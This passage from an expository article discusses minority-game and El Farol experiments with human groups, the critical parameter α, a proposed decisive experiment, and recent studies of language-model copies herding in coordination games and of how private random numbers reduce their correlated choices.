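Both rules have exact counterparts in the minority game. A direct responder stays after a win and switches after a loss, and so always chooses the last winning side, while a contrarian responder always chooses the last losing side. The two rules are opposites, so if equal numbers of people use them, their choices cancel out. Devetag and colleagues report that simulated drivers who used one of these rules, or always took the same road, closely reproduced the experimental results. In the minority game, the two rules and the two fixed choices of side are the four response modes with m = 1.

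But 42% of the participants fitted neither type. Kets suggests that some of them may have used response modes that worked well but made no intuitive sense to the experimenters. They might just as well have changed rules during the session or chosen partly at random, so their behaviour is not evidence for the physics model.

### Other explanations fit too

Kets argues that the physics model, unlike most economic learning models, explains how the average can be close to equilibrium while individuals keep switching and the fluctuations continue. The model does produce this pattern, but so do several other accounts.

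As in Arthur's bar simulation, an average close to the equilibrium value is weak evidence, since coin-tossers and herding players produce it too. Volatility and the number of winners are more informative, and the five-person groups and the teams did better than chance on these measures. The coordinated regime, a gradual move towards a pure equilibrium, or turn-taking in very small groups would each explain this. Kets mentions a route-choice experiment by Dirk Helbing and colleagues that found some evidence of turn-taking.

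Persistent switching doesn't settle the matter either, because a learning rule that eventually leads to a pure equilibrium may still be far from it after 100 rounds. Chmura and Pitz fitted an extended reinforcement model to their nine-person data, and *An Extended Reinforcement Algorithm for Estimation of Human Behaviour* (2007) compares the model with data from a second game with unequal options. Neither persistent switching nor diverse behaviour requires fixed response modes.

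One result points more specifically to the physics model. Bottazzi and Devetag's 2002 report found that groups were, on average, more efficient than the coin-toss benchmark in both senses, because more people won and past results were less useful for predicting the next winner. In the model, a large population of standard learners produces this combination, with volatility below 1 and H equal to zero, only just below α_c. Slow learners can produce it anywhere below α_c. However, these model results hold for large populations and long runs, and the experiment's groups had only five people playing 100 rounds.

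### Did any group cross the critical point?

The model's distinctive prediction is that the same kind of player will herd or coordinate depending on α. Calculating α for a laboratory group requires deciding how many past results people use. The table gives α for one, two and three results.

| Experiment | Players in each game | Rounds | α with one result | α with two results | α with three results |
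|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chmura and colleagues (Jena) | 3 | 50 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Devetag and colleagues | 3 teams | 100 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| Bottazzi and Devetag | 5 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Chmura and Pitz | 9 | 100 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Płatkowski and Ramsza | 15 | – | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The critical value of 0.34 applies when each player has two strategy tables. Groups of three or five are above α_c even if they use only the latest result, so using more past results cannot move them across it. A nine-person group would cross it when going from one past result to two, and a 15-person group when going from two to three. α is not defined for Linde and colleagues' experiment, because participants devised their own strategies instead of drawing a fixed number of tables. The critical value also does not apply to the market entry and route-choice games, because their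 options are unequal.

People may also consider more than two rules. With three rules each, α_c rises to about 0.84, so a group of five would be below it if they used one or two past results and above it if they used three. This makes Bottazzi and Devetag's finding about longer records hard to interpret. A longer record should raise volatility if people have two rules each, since the group starts above α_c, but should at first lower it if they have three. Either result is therefore compatible with the model unless we know how many rules people consider.

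#### Why a longer record is not a longer memory

The number of results on the screen is only a rough guide to m, because participants can remember results that are no longer displayed and ignore some of those on the screen. Kets reports that when Bottazzi and Devetag showed only the latest result, people's choices were related to their own choices in the previous two rounds. With a longer record, their choices were related to those in the previous three rounds, so the number of rounds did not match the length of the display in any simple way.

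The model also requires everyone to respond to the same list of winning sides. People who tend to repeat their own last choice are responding to something else, so two of them may act differently after the same history. A longer record may also help people in ways unrelated to response modes, for instance by showing that neither side wins more often in the long run.

#### One person among programmed players

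*The Interactive Minority Game* (2003) comes closest to testing people on both sides of α_c. Hundreds of people played over the web, each against 94 programmed agents. α ranged from 0.04 to 0.67, corresponding to memories of two to six results. As the game became harder, people moved from following short-term trends to repeating patterns of choices regardless of the history, and they still did better than if they had chosen at random.

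This experiment shows how a person copes with the two regimes, but not whether people create them, because one person barely affects A and the programmed agents determine almost all of the volatility. None of the experiments described here showed that a group of people moved from one regime to the other. Płatkowski and Ramsza's 15 students are the most likely to have done so, because their information varied and their group was large enough, but changing what people see does not prove that the m they use changed.

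### What a decisive experiment would vary

A better experiment would control the number of possible histories directly. Following Cavagna's simulations, it would show all the players the same randomly chosen symbol in each round instead of the past results. Each participant would also receive two tables that assign a side to every symbol and would choose only which table to use. This would fix both the number of histories and the number of response modes. The experiment would test how people learn to choose between response modes, though not whether they naturally think in them.

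Suppose 25 people play with two symbols and then with 16, while other groups play in the reverse order. α would be 0.08 with two symbols and 0.64 with 16. If people learn by the standard rule, the two-step cycle would produce a volatility of roughly 3 with two symbols, so about nine people would win in an average round. With 16 symbols, the theory for large populations gives a volatility of about 0.22, so between 11 and 12 would win. If everyone chose by tossing a coin, the average would be 10.5 winners.

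Two further comparisons would test whether α itself matters. Thirteen people with eight symbols have nearly the same α as 25 people with 16, so the two groups should have similar volatility. Giving everyone a third table in the 16-symbol condition should move the group into the herding regime, because it would raise α_c above the group's α of 0.64.

The experiment could also distinguish the physics model from basic reinforcement learning. People who learn only about the two sides and ignore the symbols should behave the same way with two symbols as with 16. People who update only the table they just used would not give undeserved points to the other table, so they should have less reason to keep switching.

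Finding no herding with two symbols would not be enough to reject the model, because people who respond weakly to differences in score can avoid herding even when α is far below α_c. The inertia in Bottazzi and Devetag's groups suggests that some people may be slow to respond. The experimenter would therefore have to measure how strongly people's choice between tables depends on the tables' past scores. Checking whether the winning sides follow the two-step cycle would also help.

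The main practical difficulty is the number of rounds needed. In *Probabilistic learning and emergent coordination in a non-cooperative game with heterogeneous agents* (1999), Bottazzi and Devetag found that simulated play settles most slowly near the memory length with the lowest volatility. By the rule of thumb for simulations, 16 symbols would require about 3,200 rounds before measurement began, but the laboratory sessions lasted only 50 to 200 rounds. Herding should be visible much sooner, because the first large crowd forms when a symbol appears for the second time. Smaller groups need fewer symbols and so fewer rounds, but the difference between the regimes is also smaller. For example, nine people with two symbols would have a volatility of only about 2.

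## Testing language models in the game

Copies of one language model all start the minority game with the same habits, unlike people. In most experiments, researchers send each copy a description of the situation and recent results, then ask it to choose. The copies have no response modes or virtual scores, so these experiments test how far the theory extends to players who reason alike.

### Language models at the bar

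Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 copies of GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) on a grid with a bar in the middle. At each step, a copy could move one square and message others nearby. The prompt set no goal and only told copies inside the bar whether the bar was comfortable. It was comfortable when fewer than 12 copies were inside.

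In ten runs of 1,000 steps, attendance settled slightly above the threshold. The copies responded to crowding, since those inside stayed in 76.5% of steps when the bar was comfortable but in only 42.4% when it was crowded. A bar that is always slightly too full is still a poor result by Arthur's standard, because nobody there enjoys the evening. When Takata and colleagues replaced the bar with a library, the copies no longer gathered in groups before going in, so their behaviour depended partly on what GPT-4o associates with bars. The experiment is only loosely related to the minority game, because the copies could talk and had no payoff to maximise.

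In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four language models repeatedly decided whether to use a resource with room for one or two. They were told the payoffs and could not communicate. The larger models were GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. With four players and two places, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Players who each used the resource with probability one half would overload it in 31.25% of rounds. With three players and one place, players who each used it with probability one third would overload it in 25.9% of rounds.

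These figures don't establish that larger models coordinate worse, because the 43 runs also differed in the number of players, the capacity, the personalities assigned in the prompts and how randomness was added to choices. Personality alone could make a bigger difference than model size. With three players and one place, larger models overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds when told to be cautious and 89% when told to be optimistic.

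The 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with how Mori and Johnson clustered the players. They put 19 of the 20 larger-model players from the four-player runs in a cluster whose members took part in an overload in only 20.6% of rounds on average. An overload requires at least three of the four players, so if overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds, the average player took part in one in at least 54% of rounds.

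Overload can also occur without herding. Three players who each go 80% of the time, independently of each other, overload a place with room for one in about 90% of rounds. Researchers have to measure the correlation between copies' choices to find out whether the copies move together.

### Adding copies of a stronger model

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, measured this correlation in a minority game with 11 players and m = 3. Some players were copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to low reasoning effort, and the rest were copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same family. The prompt showed each player the last three winning sides, its own last three choices and payoffs, and its total score. It did not include which models the others were.

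Winners received +1 and losers −1. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and Chong and colleagues analysed the last 50. The advantage in the table is Pro's average payoff minus Flash-Lite's, calculated before rounding.

| Copies of Pro | Runs | Pro's payoff | Flash-Lite's payoff | Pro's advantage | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | – | −0.26 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.13 | −0.25 | +0.11 | 0.89 |
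| 2 | 3 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.46 | −0.13 | −0.33 | 1.60 |
| 11 | 2 | −0.40 | – | – | 2.59 |

A single copy of Pro lost less than the Flash-Lite players, two or three copies had no advantage, and six did much worse. The five remaining Flash-Lite players benefited because the six copies of Pro often crowded onto one side and left the other to them.

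With so few runs, the small differences mean little. The advantage of +0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it could easily be chance. The reversal with six copies is clearer, since Pro did worse in both runs, by 0.25 and 0.41.

### The adoption threshold

Chong and colleagues also calculated how many players can use a stronger model before its advantage disappears. Suppose that after a given history, each weaker player chooses a certain side with probability 1/2 + ε. Each stronger player recognises this and chooses the other side with probability q. If f is the share of stronger players, the average imbalance per player, measured towards the weaker players' preferred side, is

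D = 2ε(1 − f) − (2q − 1)f.

As long as D is positive, the weaker players' preferred side is usually the crowded one and the stronger players tend to win. D falls to zero at the threshold

f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

This threshold is lower for a more reliable model because fewer copies are enough to fill the less crowded side. If ε is 0.1, the threshold is 25% when q is 0.8 and 17% when q is 1.

The stronger players' results above the threshold depend on whether they adjust to each other. In the herding benchmark, they all keep following the same rule. In a large population, this gives them an advantage of 2q − 1 + 2ε below the threshold and an equally large disadvantage above it. In the sharing benchmark, they split between the two sides as well as possible and keep an advantage of 2ε/f above the threshold. Their reliability no longer matters there because they compete only for the places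 that the weaker players leave open.

The all-Flash-Lite games gave an estimate of 0.039 for ε, and the games with one copy of Pro gave 0.737 for q. With these values, the predicted threshold is 0.14, or between one and two players out of 11. The measured advantage disappeared at about 0.13. The close agreement is partly luck, because with so few rounds the predicted threshold could lie anywhere from 0.07 to 0.25.

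The two benchmarks differ most with six copies of Pro. For 11 players, the expected advantage is −0.30 under herding and +0.36 under sharing. The measured advantage was −0.33, close to the herding benchmark. The results with two and three copies were also much closer to herding than to sharing.

But the reversal does not show that Pro had worked out what the weaker players would do. Six copies of Pro are a majority of the 11 players, so they tend to lose if they share any rule. Chong and colleagues calculated that a shared rule unrelated to the weaker players' behaviour would give −0.28, almost the same as herding. Pro opposed the weaker players' preferred side in only 54% of cases, compared with 60% under the herding benchmark and 50% under an unrelated rule.

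### Why α does not predict what copies do

If 11 players toss coins, each loses an average of about 0.25 per round. Players in the all-Flash-Lite population lost an average of 0.26, with a volatility of 1.00, so they did about as well as chance. Players in the all-Pro population lost an average of 0.40, so about 3.3 of them won per round, compared with 4.1 for coin tossing.

With m = 3 and 11 players, α is 8/11, or 0.73, well above the critical value of 0.34 for players with two response modes each. At this α, the equations for large populations give a volatility of about 0.26. Neither population's volatility was close to that, and the players in the stronger population herded.

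One reason is that α predicts coordination only if players draw their response modes independently. Their choices then start out uncorrelated, and learning can make them slightly negatively correlated. Copies of one model start out positively correlated. If ρ is the average correlation between two players' choices, and each player chooses both sides equally often, then

σ²/N = 1 + (N − 1)ρ.

Chong and colleagues measured a correlation (ρ) of 0.16 in the all-Pro population, which implies a volatility of 2.6, in line with the observed value. A volatility of 0.26 would have required a ρ of about −0.07. If 101 copies had the same correlation, their volatility would be 17. The typical imbalance would then grow in proportion to the population, as in the herding regime.

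An extreme case shows why more histories would not solve this. Suppose all 11 players held the same two tables. Whenever one table was ahead, they would all use it and lose, however long the tables were. The counting argument for the critical point gives each player one number to adjust, but players who always behave alike share one number, even though α counts each of them separately.

This game also differed from the standard one because the prompt showed only three rounds, so the models could not learn over a long period which choices worked after each history. Another difference is that nobody knows how many response modes a language model effectively has. If each model had three instead of two, the game would be in the herding regime even if the players drew their modes independently.

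The form of the crowding still suggests shared habits rather than the two-step cycle, since a single copy of Pro tended to choose the same side each time a given history came up. This tendency was strong enough to explain the correlations in games with two, three and six copies.

Copies of a model also choose alike when they are rewarded for differing. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name things such as a city or a colour, and rewarded pairs of copies for giving different answers. The copies gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for pairs of people. With no reward for matching or differing, copies matched 58% of the time and people 14%, so the models responded to the incentive but were much more alike to begin with.

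Larger populations can show both kinds of crowding. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads for 60 rounds. When the agents knew only their own travel times, they moved back and forth together. In one round, all 29 agents on the slower road switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 on the same road. After a shared tip and warning, about 96% settled on one road and stayed there. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, one of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching.

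### Making copies behave differently

If similarity between copies causes the crowding, giving each copy different information might reduce it. Chong and colleagues tested this by adding a private random number between 0 and 1 to every player's prompt, which the player could use or ignore. The correlation between copies of Pro fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in games with two copies and from 0.25 to 0.09 in games with six, but hardly changed in games with three. Pro did not regain an advantage, though the result for six copies, −0.24, comes from a single run.

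Their theory helps explain why. If each stronger player replaces its choice with a coin toss at a fixed rate, the threshold rises, but the advantage still reverses beyond it. To keep an advantage, the stronger players have to randomise more as their share grows. With the estimates above, six copies of Pro would each have to toss a coin about 86% of the time. In the experiment, Pro's choices matched the simplest rule for using the number, "choose A if it is below one half", 58% of the time. That would happen if about a sixth of the choices followed this rule and the rest were unrelated to the number.

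Newer models differ in how they use such numbers. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), nine copies of a model chose simultaneously between a server that could complete six jobs and another that could complete two. All the copies saw evidence that the larger server had recovered from a failure. The best possible total was eight jobs, and players would average 7.4 if each chose independently, using the same optimal probability. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every job to the larger server and completed about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9.

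Adding private random numbers raised the total to about 7.4 for both Sol and Gemini, even though the prompt did not explain what the numbers were for. Luna and Haiku still sent nearly everything to the larger server. Ezaki and colleagues then distributed the same set of numbers to Sol and Gemini in two ways. In some groups all nine copies got the same number, and in others each copy got a different one.

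| Model | Jobs completed, same number | Jobs completed, different numbers | Share choosing larger server, same number | Share choosing larger server, different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.12 | 7.25 | 74% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.50 | 7.25 | 66% | 67% |

The overall share choosing each server barely changed, so the improvement came from copies in the same group making different choices. This is much stronger evidence about the effect of similarity than the pilot with Gemini 3.1 provided, because each result comes from 24 groups. But it covers a single decision between unequal options and doesn't show whether the benefit would last in a repeated minority game.

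Some models can find a difference between the players to use in place of a random number. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told models that they were playing one-shot games against copies of themselves. In games that reward different choices, several small open-weight models came close to the worst possible result, while GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best. Two copies with identical prompts and two options will choose differently at most half the time on average, so Luna must have used some difference between the prompts, probably the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2" that the researchers gave the copies. Such labels would be less useful among 11 players, who would also need a shared rule for assigning labels to sides.

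In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B play El Farol for 20 rounds. The copies' combined payoff tended to be lower when they could see more of each other's past choices.

Another option is to use different models. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models gave the same answer less often than pairs of copies. Mixing models may help less as they improve, because *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models make more strongly correlated choices in simulated financial markets.

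Diversity can also make crowding worse. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, simulated seven players using small, old models such as GPT-2. The models forecast demand, and a separate program turned their forecasts into choices. The comparison was with players who chose independently at random, at a rate matched to the capacity. Combining different models with learning produced more overloads than random choice when there was room for fewer than about half the players, and fewer overloads when there was room for more. The minority game, in which just under half the players can win, is close to the point where the effect reverses.
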